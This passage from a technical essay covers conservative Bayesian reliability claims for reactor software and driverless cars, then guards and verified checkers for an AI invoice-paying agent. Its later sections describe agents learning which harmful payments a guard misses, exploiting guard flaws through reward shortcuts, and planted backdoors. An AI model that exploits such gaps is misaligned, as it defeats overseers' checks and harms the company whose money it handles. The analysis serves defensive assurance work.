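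The check requires more evidence because somebody has to justify each statement of prior belief, of which there are two in the simple version of this example and nine in the larger one. More failure-free tests may not help, because they are as likely under total dependence as under perfection. The assessor with a 5% doubt who wants 99% confidence in the shutdown program would have to reduce that doubt to about 0.7% by other means. For example, engineers could plant known faults to see whether the oracle detects them, or compare the simulator's demands with the plant's own logs.

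Each check also covers only the departures that the larger model can describe. Klotz's model has the same dependence between every pair of successive demands, so it can't represent failures that cluster in a particular season. Salako and Muhammad's models allow for logs that omit the kind of failure, but not for logs that record it incorrectly. If an analyst records a missed danger as a correct decision, it enters even their most conservative theorem as a success.

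## What can be claimed for driverless cars and other software that keeps changing?

A reactor's shutdown program may stay the same for years, so its past operating record still applies, but a driverless car's software changes while the fleet is still collecting evidence. Much of that software also relies on *machine learning*, in which a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of rules written by engineers, and engineers can't yet prove such a program correct as a whole. Assessors therefore depend heavily on road testing, and the accident rates they want would be hard to demonstrate even if the software never changed.

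### Hundreds of millions of miles

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The human rate in the United States in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the RAND analysis requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. This figure comes from the usual sample-size formula, with each mile treated as a demand.

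A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average in that distance, so it would have a 5% chance of passing this test. A fleet 100 times safer would have a 97% chance.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that the driverless car company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by 2020. Driving 20 million miles without a death would give 95% confidence only that the death rate was below about 14 times the rate for human drivers. Waymo had also simulated more than 10 billion miles, but these count as evidence only as far as the assessor trusts the simulator.

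Claims about more frequent events take less driving to support. For example, it takes about 30 million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once in 10 million miles. However, a low crash rate does not show that the death rate is low, because the deaths might come from a few rare situations that add little to the total number of crashes.

### What a prior belief adds

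Zhao and colleagues apply conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to the same question. Their assessor is 90% confident, before any road testing, that the car has reached its developers' goal of a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers' rate. The assessor is also certain that the rate is at least one death in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre can burst even on a car with perfect software.

If there are no deaths in n miles, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at the goal, g, and the other 10% just above the human rate, h. The guaranteed confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver is then

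0.9(1 − g)ⁿ / [0.9(1 − g)ⁿ + 0.1(1 − h)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% confident that the goal is met needs 476 million miles. The table gives both methods' results for other distances.

| Miles without a death | Highest death rate not ruled out with 95% classical confidence | Guaranteed confidence in matching humans, 90% prior belief in the goal | Same, 10% prior belief |
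|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 14 times human | 91.8% | 12% |
| 69 million | 4 times human | 95% | 19% |
| 100 million | 2.7 times human | 96.4% | 25% |
| 275 million | equal to human | 99.4% | 68% |
| 476 million | 0.6 times human | 99.9% | 95% |

The first 20 million miles change either assessor's confidence by only about two percentage points, so an assessor who reports 91.8% confidence after that distance is mostly reporting what they believed before the driving began. The two methods require the same mileage when the prior confidence in the goal is about 50%, although "95% confidence" means something different in each.

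It is hard to justify a 90% belief that such an ambitious goal has been met. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the justification might come from a relatively simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers could verify without verifying the learned components. But they say that justifying strong enough beliefs remains an unsolved problem. The method is easier to use for less demanding targets. An operator of farm or factory vehicles might want to show that they fail less than once per 1,000 miles. With a 90% prior belief that the rate is below one failure per 10,000 miles, this takes about 830 miles without failure, compared with about 3,000 using the classical method.

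### After one death

A fleet that drives hundreds of millions of miles will probably be involved in a fatal accident. Suppose the company then finds no fault in the car and asks to continue testing the same software. With the 90% prior belief, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires about 1.56 billion miles in total to regain 95% confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers, up from 69 million before the death. With a uniform prior, the total required after the death would be only about 435 million.

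The increase is so large because the worst case now puts the 90% probability at the lowest rate the assessor allows, one death in 10¹⁵ miles, and a single death is very strong evidence that the car is not that safe. If the assessor is instead certain that no car will do better than one death in 10 billion miles, since other drivers will sometimes crash into it, the requirement falls to about 500 million miles. After one death, the choice of minimum rate changes the required mileage by a factor of three, though an assessor could easily treat it as a formality.

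The method becomes almost absurdly strict when there are many deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a car with 43 deaths would need to drive to support a claim that it is 20% safer than human drivers. The classical calculation requires 5 billion miles and CBI requires 79 billion. Over 79 billion miles, 43 deaths would be one-sixteenth of the rate claimed. They defend the difference on grounds of public safety, but an assessor who expected deaths would do better to state more detailed beliefs about how often they might happen.

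### Each release is a new program

A company would probably change the software after a fatal accident, and would be releasing other updates anyway. Strictly speaking, the miles driven before an update belong to a different program. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore accepts testing as evidence for a reliability claim only if the tests used the same version of the software. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 similarly requires evidence from past use to come from an identical system in identical conditions.

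One alternative is to study the trend across releases. Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo data containing 528 *disengagements*, the occasions when a human driver took over from the software. The models that predicted best gave a median distance to the next disengagement of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. Such estimates are useful for planning tests, but no growth model can rule out that the latest change made the software less reliable. Disengagements may also become rarer without the car becoming safer, because human drivers who come to trust the software may become slower to intervene.

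Discarding the whole record after each update also seems wrong. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, concede that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare. They consider the old record still relevant, though a little less so, and it is difficult to say how much less.

### Replacing a program with a better one

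Regulators already accept some arguments of this kind. The United States has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least as safe as before. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) expresses this idea as a probability that the new system's pfd is no higher than the old one's.

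Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that a plant's old shutdown program has a pfd no higher than 0.001, and 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. Before anyone tests the replacement, the worst-case probability that it fails on the next demand is about 0.11, because the assessor has set no limit on how bad the replacement could be if it is worse. Ten failure-free demands reduce this probability to 0.005, and 1,000 reduce it to 0.00104. Further failure-free demands barely lower it, since the old program's pfd might be exactly 0.001 and the replacement might only equal it.

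A chance of perfection removes this floor. If the old program has a 50% probability of being perfect, there is at least a 40% probability that both programs are. The worst-case probability of failure is then about 0.00036 after 1,000 failure-free demands and 0.000037 after 10,000.

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor can be too optimistic if they use their beliefs about the old program's pfd as the prior for the new one, even when they are certain that the new program is no worse. In one example, the old program's pfd has an average of about 0.001. After the new program handles 100,000 demands without failure, this prior gives a probability of failure on the next demand of about 0.000009, while the worst case is 0.000026. The difference arises because an improvement can turn a program that would have failed the test into one that is just good enough to pass, which makes passing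 weaker evidence about the new program.

#### A new version after 69 million miles

Zhao, Salako and colleagues ask the same question about a driverless car. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which gives 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The company then releases version B. The table shows how far B has to drive without a death to support the same claim.

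| Prior confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last result is strange, because an assessor who ignored version A and started with a 90% prior belief that B meets the developers' goal would need only 69 million miles. The assessor in the table has no such direct belief about B and has to rely on the comparison with A. By the same formula, relying on the comparison is better than starting again only if the confidence that B is no worse than A is above about 95%.

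The same calculation applies if the company moves unchanged software from one city to another. The assessor then needs confidence that the new city's roads are no more dangerous than the old city's.

### When a longer record makes things worse

Another odd result of this model is that the guaranteed confidence in B can fall as A drives more miles without a death. Suppose the assessor is 99% confident that B is no worse than A, and B has not yet driven at all. The guaranteed confidence in B is 98.8% if A has driven a billion miles without a death, but only 77% if A has driven 30 billion.

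In the worst case, the 1% doubt is the probability that version A almost never kills anyone while version B is slightly more dangerous than a human driver. Each further mile that A drives without a death makes it more plausible that A is almost perfect, and also that B is worse than A. No fleet is likely to drive 30 billion miles without a death, but A's record can stop helping the case for B much earlier. In some of Salako and colleagues' examples, with 95% confidence in the improvement, this happens at around 500 million miles.

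Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, trace the problem to what the assessor means by "no worse". The assessor may know only that programs developed by the newer method are usually no worse than those developed by the older one. If the older program, A, then proves to be exceptionally good, the assessor has little reason to expect the newer program, B, to be as good. An assessor with evidence about the change itself can make a stronger claim, that B has a 99% chance of being no worse than A whatever A's true failure rate is. They call this stronger claim *unconditional improvement*.

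For example, engineers might add an independent monitor that can stop the car in an emergency. If they do this correctly, B can fail only in situations where A would also have failed. The remaining doubt is whether they made a mistake in the design or the analysis, and there is no reason for such mistakes to become more likely as A's record grows.

Under this stronger belief, confidence in B rises steadily as A's record grows. Its limit is given by the same formula as for a single car, with the belief in improvement replacing the belief in the developers' goal. An assessor who is 99% confident in the improvement can approach 99% confidence in B before B has driven a mile. One who is only 93% confident would need B to drive about 33 million miles to reach 95%, however far A had driven.

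The evidence for this belief has to come from how often earlier changes of the same kind made things worse. The belief seems much easier to defend for an added monitor than for a retrained component, which might handle new situations better but fail in some that the old version handled well.

### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car whose software stays the same while the season changes. They count driving scenarios instead of miles. In their invented example, 14% of winter scenarios are difficult, for reasons such as rain or darkness, but only 9% of summer ones are. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer than in winter, and 80% confident, for each season, that the probability of failure per scenario is at most 0.0001. The assessor wants to show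 that the summer probability is at most 0.001.

The paper reports that, with 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. In its calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. These figures appear too high. The formula that Salako and colleagues published in 2021 for the same kind of beliefs gives only 84.7% with the winter record. Without that record, one prior that fits all the stated beliefs gives 82.7%, so a guarantee of 84.4% can't be right. The corrected gain is about two percentage points instead of five and a half.

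A smaller share of difficult scenarios also supports the comparison only if the scenarios have not become harder. Summer, for example, might bring fewer wet roads but more cyclists. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, though a real fleet would probably receive several between winter and the following summer.

### Expanding in stages

A company that waited for 275 million miles of evidence before carrying any passengers might never start. It could instead begin with a few cars and use their record to justify a larger fleet, as Rushby and colleagues suggested for new types of aircraft. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini have developed this idea for driverless cars and called it *confidence bootstrapping*. In Salako and Muhammad's summary, CBI gives a lower bound on the probability of safe operation over a limited future period, and the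 company matches each stage of deployment to that bound. This limits the risk early on, when the evidence is weakest.

Suppose a car has driven 10 million test miles without a death and the company wants to choose the length of the first public stage. We use the same two prior beliefs as before, 90% or 10% confidence that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver. The table shows the worst-case chance of at least one death during the stage.

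| Length of the stage | Human drivers over the same distance | Car, 90% prior belief in the goal | Car, 10% prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million miles | 1.1% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 10 million miles | 10% | 2.7% | 52% |
| 100 million miles | 66% | 8% | 84% |

With the 90% belief, a first stage of a million miles carries a risk of at most 0.4%, which is lower than the risk if human drivers covered the same distance. But in the worst case, this 0.4% is an average over about a 96% chance that the car meets its goal and a 4% chance that it is nine times as deadly as a human driver. Passengers and other road users in the first stage are exposed to that 4% chance.

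If the million miles pass without a death, the record grows to 11 million miles. The company can then drive another 1.1 million miles at about the same risk, and so on. Reaching 275 million miles takes 35 stages that each add 10% to the record. The worst-case chance of a death along the way is about 11%, assuming that the software and the conditions never change. Human drivers would have about a 94% chance of causing at least one death over the same distance.

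A 100-million-mile stage compares even better with human drivers than a small one does, but small stages protect the public in case the prior belief is badly wrong. If the car is really ten times as deadly as a human driver, it would cause on average about 0.1 deaths in a million miles, but about 11 in 100 million if the company didn't stop early.

The assessor may also be able to limit the initial risk with a weaker claim that would hold even if the main one were false. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, uses such "backup" claims to explain why regulators like to see evidence that seems superfluous once a developer has argued for a very low accident rate. Suppose the car had no test record. With only the 90% belief, the worst-case chance of a death in the first million miles would be about 10%, because there is a 10% chance that the belief is wrong, and the car might then be certain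 to kill someone. If the assessor could be sure that the car was at most ten times as deadly as a human driver, the worst-case chance would fall to about 1%. After 10 million miles without a death, the backup claim would no longer make any difference, because the death rate that produces the worst case would already be below that limit.

Updates remain a problem with bootstrapping. A company that expanded through 35 stages would almost certainly release new software and move into new cities along the way, so each stage would need its own argument that the changes had not made the car less safe. If there were one release per stage, and each had an independent 1% chance of making the car more dangerous, the chance that none of them did would be only about 70%. A single death would also disrupt the schedule, because the company would need a long driving record to recover from it.

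## Which parts of an AI system could carry a claim of perfection?

A driverless car's planning software is too complicated to prove correct, but engineers may be able to prove something about a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop. Other AI systems divide in a similar way. Suppose a company uses an AI assistant to pay its invoices. A language model reads each invoice and proposes a payment, and ordinary code then decides whether to send the proposal to the bank. In Salako and Muhammad's car example, the corresponding parts are the "doer" and the "checker", and a "fallback" takes over if the checker rejects the doer's proposal.

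### Why not the model itself?

One critical failure reduces a program's probability of perfection to zero, and language models tend to fail soon after release. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day. They add that someone could plant a backdoor in a model, and testers who didn't know the trigger would have practically no chance of finding it.

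A model with no known failures would hardly have a stronger claim to perfection. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of how each critical component behaves, which they consider infeasible for learned components. A proof would also need a specification, and nobody can write down exactly which strings of text are genuine invoices. An assessor can still count how often the model proposes a wrong payment, so the model can serve as channel A in the two-channel system, because that channel needs only a failure rate.

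### Four parts that engineers might prove

The table shows what a proof could establish about four simpler parts of the invoice system.

| Part | What engineers could prove | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission check | Every payment that passes the check goes to an account on the approved list | Whether the right accounts are on the list, and whether the company owes the money |
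| Isolation layer | A program that the assistant writes and runs can use only the files and connections assigned to it | Hardware flaws, leaks that the formal model of the computer omits, and whether those files and connections were safe to assign |
| Proof checker | The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules of its logic | Whether the theorem says what the company needs |
| Blocking rule | No single payment above £10,000 passes without a person's approval | Harm from smaller payments, including a large payment split into several |

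All four properties concern data that the part can read directly. The permission check compares an account number with a list and doesn't have to identify the account's owner. The check is therefore easy to specify, but the assistant can do harm without breaking the rule. Engineers could stop split payments by limiting the total paid to each supplier per day. The guard would then have to keep a record of earlier payments, and its specification would be longer and easier to get wrong.

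The permission check is also useless if there is a way around it. For example, an assistant that can send emails might ask the bank for a transfer. Littlewood and Rushby apply their probability of perfection to a channel's whole design, including the parts that aren't software, and want as little machinery as possible connecting the channels. They give the example of some heart pacemakers, in which a simple hardware "safety core" backs up the more complex software. For the invoice system, the claim of perfection would have to cover both the check and the code that sends every payment through it.

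### Rules that no guard can enforce exactly

The company might prefer a guard that stops every harmful output and allows everything else. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite string, such a guard exists only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. This is because a guard that never made a mistake would itself be that algorithm.

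The £10,000 limit passes this test, since any computer can compare two numbers. A rule against producing programs that run forever fails it, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will finish. A guard can still stop every program that runs forever if it also blocks some harmless ones, for example by rejecting any program that comes without a proof that it will finish. The theorem shows that such a guard must block infinitely many harmless programs. If there were only finitely many, engineers could list them as exceptions and make the guard perfect, which is impossible.

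The theorem does not establish how often a guard makes mistakes in practice. Real systems also limit output length, so in principle somebody could list every forbidden output, though the list would be far too long to make. For the invoice system, the bigger obstacle is probably that nobody can define "harmful payment" well enough for the theorem to apply.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting as little trust as possible in the learned components and guarding them with layers of simpler systems. Some of these guards could be conventional software simple enough for an assessor to call "possibly perfect". Their examples include an automated proof checker and a geofence, which keeps a vehicle inside a permitted area, and they refer to both the probability of perfection and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) by name. They contrast this "dependability" perspective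 with a "trustworthy" one, which tries to assure the learned components themselves. In a short position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they object that attention has been moving from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and think it should move the other way.

The geofence can work from a position reading, but many guards need to recognise what is around them. A guard that stops a car from hitting cyclists has to detect cyclists, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that many systems need both perspectives. They suggest limiting the trust placed in a guard's learned parts, for example by using several different ones or restricting the conditions in which they operate.

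Software agents have an advantage here, because their actions are already data. The invoice guard can read the destination account directly from the payment, without using a camera. But checking whether an invoice is genuine raises the cyclist problem again.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues are more ambitious. They want AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects on the world, and they call the family of designs that could provide one *guaranteed safe AI*. Each design has three components:

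- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, by a proof or by a bound on the probability of a violation.

They rate world models from Level 0, where there is none, through learned simulators and models that experts have audited, to Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world and no model is needed. They rate specifications from Level 0 to Level 7, which would cover everything people might want in all contexts. The permission check would be at Level 5 for world models because it blocks unlisted accounts whatever is happening outside, but only at Level 3 for specifications because it is a handwritten rule for one limited property. Higher-level specifications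 usually rule out Level 5 for world models, since a rule about harm, for example, depends on what happens after the payment.

A proof about harm is therefore only as good as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include this doubt. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for n steps should meet it in reality with probability at least

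(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of one in a million, the guarantee for a million payments is only about 37%. That calculation suits a world that might change at any moment. But if the doubt is about something the modellers left out from the start, it applies once rather than to each payment, like the doubt about whether a program is perfect. An assessor who was 99% confident that the model left out nothing important could then give a 99% guarantee for any number of payments. The two calculations need different evidence, and the second is much harder to justify for a model of the economy than for a model of a payment system.

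In the guaranteed safe AI framework, only the verifier's result is proved. People must estimate how much to trust the world model and judge whether the specification describes what they want. The framework's definition uses neither a probability of perfection nor conservative Bayesian inference, although both could express these doubts.

Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that any AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must itself be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. People might still be unable to understand such a model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest using a model that allows for a range of human behaviour and proving safety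 for all of it. In the invoice example, the proof would have to hold whether or not the supplier was honest, so the assistant could pay only invoices that someone had confirmed independently.

### A guardrail that estimates harm

A guard could also estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* The guard starts with a set of theories about the world, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities as evidence arrives. It rejects an action if the risk of harm is too high under any theory that is still plausible.

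Suppose that a supplier has sent new bank details and the assistant proposes to pay into the new account.

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed banks | 60% | 0.1% |
| Another firm bought the supplier | 30% | 0.2% |
| Someone mistyped the details | 8% | 20% |
| A criminal sent the details | 2% | 90% |

The average risk over the four theories is about 3.5%, so a company that accepts risks up to 10% would make the payment. The cautious guard ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest risk among the theories it keeps. With an α of 0.05, it keeps the first three and estimates the risk at 20%, so it blocks the payment. With an α of 0.01, it also keeps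 the fourth, and the estimate rises to 90%. With an α of 0.1, it drops both of the dangerous theories and estimates the risk at only 0.2%, which is less cautious than taking the average.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the guard's estimate never falls below the true risk, provided that

α < δ × prior probability of the true theory.

The true theory therefore has to be in the collection, and someone has to know roughly what its prior probability was. The researchers tested the guard on a simulated slot machine with ten levers, which explodes if a reward is too large. There were 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.00005. Nobody knows what prior probability to use for theories about companies and criminals.

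In 10,000 simulated games for each setting, a very low α made the guard reject almost everything, while an α close to 1 led to frequent explosions. At values in between, the guard did about as well as one that used the average risk. A guard given the true theory still allowed many explosions when its limit was a 10% risk per action. Each game could last 25 actions, and a 10% risk on each would give a 93% chance of an explosion.

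Like CBI, the guard is designed for the worst case that the evidence allows, but it needs a complete prior over theories rather than the few stated beliefs that CBI uses. The proof for the guard uses neither CBI nor a probability of perfection.

The proof also describes an ideal calculation that no computer could carry out for a realistic collection of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect a neural network to approximate it, and they list the network's errors as an unsolved problem. The guard would therefore contain another learned component, whose perfection is no more plausible than that of the model it checks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the idea into a guardrail called Scientist AI, which estimates the chance that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a policy. It can also reject questions with an almost impossible premise,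 because probabilities become unreliable in such cases.

### How often would training produce a dangerous guard?

In the newest version of the proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider all the predictors that a training process might produce and ask how likely it is to produce a dangerous one. That likelihood is close to a probability of imperfection, though they don't use the term. Littlewood and Rushby similarly treat a program as a random draw from all the programs its developers might have written.

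Their proof groups predictors by how well they score on the training objective. It then shows that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest proportion of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million.

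These numbers are only illustrative, because the paper proves the inequality without measuring R or C. It argues that R is small because a serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many occasions in a coordinated way, which would rarely happen by chance. It argues that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions. Nobody could check R directly by drawing predictors at random, because if R were one in a billion, it would take billions of draws to observe it.

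Even if both numbers are small, the bound would not help the company with its invoices, because a single mistaken approval is enough to send money to a criminal. A predictor that was certain not to be dangerous in the paper's sense could still be far from perfect. The paper excludes deliberate misuse, inputs designed to fool the predictor, and mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. It also measures safety against what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, and leaves open whether those data reveal the relevant dangers.

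### Combining a proof with an estimate

If the guard is also a learned model, an assessor can multiply the two failure rates only if the failures are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues note this condition when they mention using several models to detect malicious inputs. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs did not fail independently, and models trained on similar data seem likely to share weaknesses too. An assessor can make a better argument for a guard that uses conventional code and a fixed criterion.

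Suppose that the assistant proposes a harmful payment with probability 0.001. The guard's code has a 0.001 probability of being imperfect, meaning that it does not always apply its criterion correctly. The criterion itself misses 5% of the harmful payments that the assistant proposes, which is a matter of the *fidelity* of the checked property. In the worst case, imperfect code lets every harmful payment through. The probability that a given proposal is harmful and gets through is then at most

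0.001 × (0.05 + 0.001) = 0.000051.

A better proof might reduce the code's probability of imperfection from 0.001 to 0.000001. The bound would fall by only about 2%, to about 0.00005, the same percentage as in the fuel-monitor example. Halving the criterion's miss rate to 2.5% would reduce the bound to 0.000026 without any improvement in the proof.

Out of a million proposals, about 1,000 would be harmful, and the criterion would let about 50 of those through even if the code were perfect. The possibility that the code is imperfect would add about one more on average, but there is a 99.9% chance that it would add none and a 0.1% chance that it would add up to 950.

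The calculation assumes that imperfect code doesn't make harmful proposals more likely, the same independence assumption that justifies the two-channel formula. It also assumes that the assessor's doubts about the two numbers are unrelated. The criterion's misses and the code's faults can be linked, because adding their probabilities still gives a valid bound. But the 5% has to be the criterion's miss rate on the harmful payments that this assistant proposes. If engineers measured that rate on old frauds, and the criterion misses 40% of the assistant's harmful proposals, the bound should be 0.0004.

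Common causes of failure add to this total. If the assistant and the guard use the same supplier database, one false entry could make both fail. Allowing 0.00001 for such causes, the figure used in British nuclear guidance, raises the total to about 0.000061. This allowance is ten times what the guard's code contributes.

Testing can support the 5%. If a criterion catches all of 59 harmful payments, that shows with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 20. Collecting 59 harmful payments from normal use would take about 59,000 proposals, and a fraudulent payment may go undiscovered for months. Salako and Muhammad say that the rule for deciding whether a checker was right must not depend on the checker's own score. This matters here because a company that investigates only blocked payments would never find the harmful ones the guard missed.

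### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to be practical only for small, valuable programs, because specialists had to construct most of the proof. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues expected machine learning to make verification much easier. Later that year, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It writes its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People had first translated the problems into Lean, so AlphaProof did not have to interpret the original wording.

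Success in mathematics is only indirect evidence about the cost of verifying software, which also involves compilers, operating systems and other details that mathematicians can ignore. But the work could be divided the same way, with an AI writing the proof and a small checker rejecting any proof that has an invalid step. The AI then doesn't have to be trustworthy, and its failed attempts use up only computing time. Much of the trust is placed in the checker instead, so if a company uses the same checker for all its guards, a fault in it could affect every guard.

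If proofs took less work, engineers could prove code they would otherwise leave unproved, such as the code that routes payments through the guard, and this could make perfection more plausible. Most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were at the boundary with unverified code. Suppose a guard's probability of imperfection is 0.01, of which 0.006 comes from doubt about the specification, 0.003 from unproved code and 0.001 from everything else. Proving the rest of the code would reduce the total to 0.007, but further proof about the code could not reduce the 0.006 that comes from doubt about the specification.

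For example, the company might ask an AI for a guard that prevents it from paying the same invoice twice. The specification identifies an invoice by its number, and the AI supplies code with a proof that the checker accepts. A supplier then resends an invoice under a new number, and the company pays it a second time. If the AI also wrote the specification, the same misunderstanding could be in the specification, the code and the theorem, and the three would still be consistent with one another.

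Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale on which specifications that AI writes and people audit in full are at Level 5 of 7. Someone who knows how suppliers actually send bills still has to read the specification and notice what is missing. If AI makes code and proofs easy enough to produce that a company can verify a hundred guards instead of one, that person will have a hundred specifications to read.

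## Does the two-channel bound hold when one channel is an AI agent?

In the invoice system, the AI assistant can be channel A and the verified permission check channel B. The assistant fails on an invoice if it proposes a payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. Money reaches such an account only if the check also lets the payment through. If the assistant fails on one invoice in 1,000 and the check has a 0.01 probability of being imperfect, the two-channel formula puts the risk of such a payment at no more than 0.00001 per invoice, or one in 100,000.

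Littlewood and Rushby derived that formula for channels that do not react to each other. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools, can learn what a guard blocks and adjust its behavior. This leaves one step of the derivation valid but can invalidate the other.

### Errors that fall on the guard's weak points

The derivation already assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so it allows for an agent whose errors are all ones the guard misses. It also allows for some persistence. An assistant that tries again after every refusal is more likely to hit a flaw in the check, but its first forbidden proposal on an invoice comes before any refusal it could learn from. If it starts each invoice afresh, the proportion of invoices on which it fails is still 0.001, as long as the assessor counts invoices instead of proposals.

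This allowance covers faults in the check, but not harm that the rule cannot detect. For the guard whose criterion misses 5% of harmful payments, the earlier calculation gave a risk of about 0.00005. An agent that learned which harmful payments the criterion misses might propose only those. The guard would then stop none of them, and the risk would be 0.001, the same as for the assistant alone.

### When the agent's conduct depends on the flaw

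The other step replaces "A's chance of failing, if B is imperfect" with A's ordinary failure rate. Littlewood and Rushby justify this by arguing that perfection is a property of B as a whole, not of any one demand. This is true of a verified permission check as well as a reactor's hard-wired backup. But the step also requires A to behave the same way whether or not B is flawed, which is easy to accept for a reactor program that cannot respond to a design fault in the backup.

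Suppose instead that the assistant proposes a forbidden payment on one invoice in 1,000 if the check is sound, and on every invoice if the check is flawed. The bound is then 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, a thousand times higher than before. This extreme case does not show that any real agent behaves this way.

The result depends on whether 0.001 is the assistant's true average over sound and flawed guards or only its rate behind a sound guard. A forbidden payment can't go through unless the assistant proposes it, so if 0.001 were the true average, the system could not fail more often than that. In the extreme case, however, the true average is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.011. An assessor who tested the assistant only behind a sound guard would have estimated PA at about one eleventh of its true value.

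An agent's behavior could come to depend on a flaw in the guard even if the agent has no plan to deceive. If developers train an agent by rewarding completed tasks and the guard in the training environment has a gap, the agent earns rewards for whatever gets through, which it would not earn if the guard were sound. OpenAI's guidelines for safer training advise developers to avoid rewarding such shortcuts, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

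Most agents would presumably lie somewhere between the two cases. Let d be the chance that the agent would find and use a flaw if the guard had one, and suppose that it otherwise fails at its usual rate. Then

system pfd ≤ PB × [d + (1 − d) × PA].

The table keeps PA at 0.001 and PB at 0.01.

| Chance that the agent would find and use a flaw (d) | Bound for one invoice | Expected forbidden payments in 10,000 invoices, at most |
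|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.00002 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.00011 | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00101 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

A one-in-1,000 chance that the agent would exploit a flaw doubles the bound. To keep most of the benefit of multiplying the two probabilities, the assessor has to be about as sure that the agent would not exploit a flaw as that it will not fail on an ordinary invoice.

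Littlewood and Rushby's allowance for common causes, C, was meant for doubts that are linked in the assessor's mind. It does not cover the link here, which would remain even if the assessor knew pA and pB exactly. Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule of multiplying the claims and adding the doubts does not remove this link either, because the rule starts from the product pA × pB. The rule would work if the claim about A covered the agent's conduct behind a flawed guard.

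Littlewood and Rushby also run the derivation in the other direction and argue that a failure of A gives no information about whether B is perfect. But an operator who learned only that the extreme assistant had failed by proposing a forbidden payment would have to raise the probability that the check is flawed from 1% to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001), or about 91%.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

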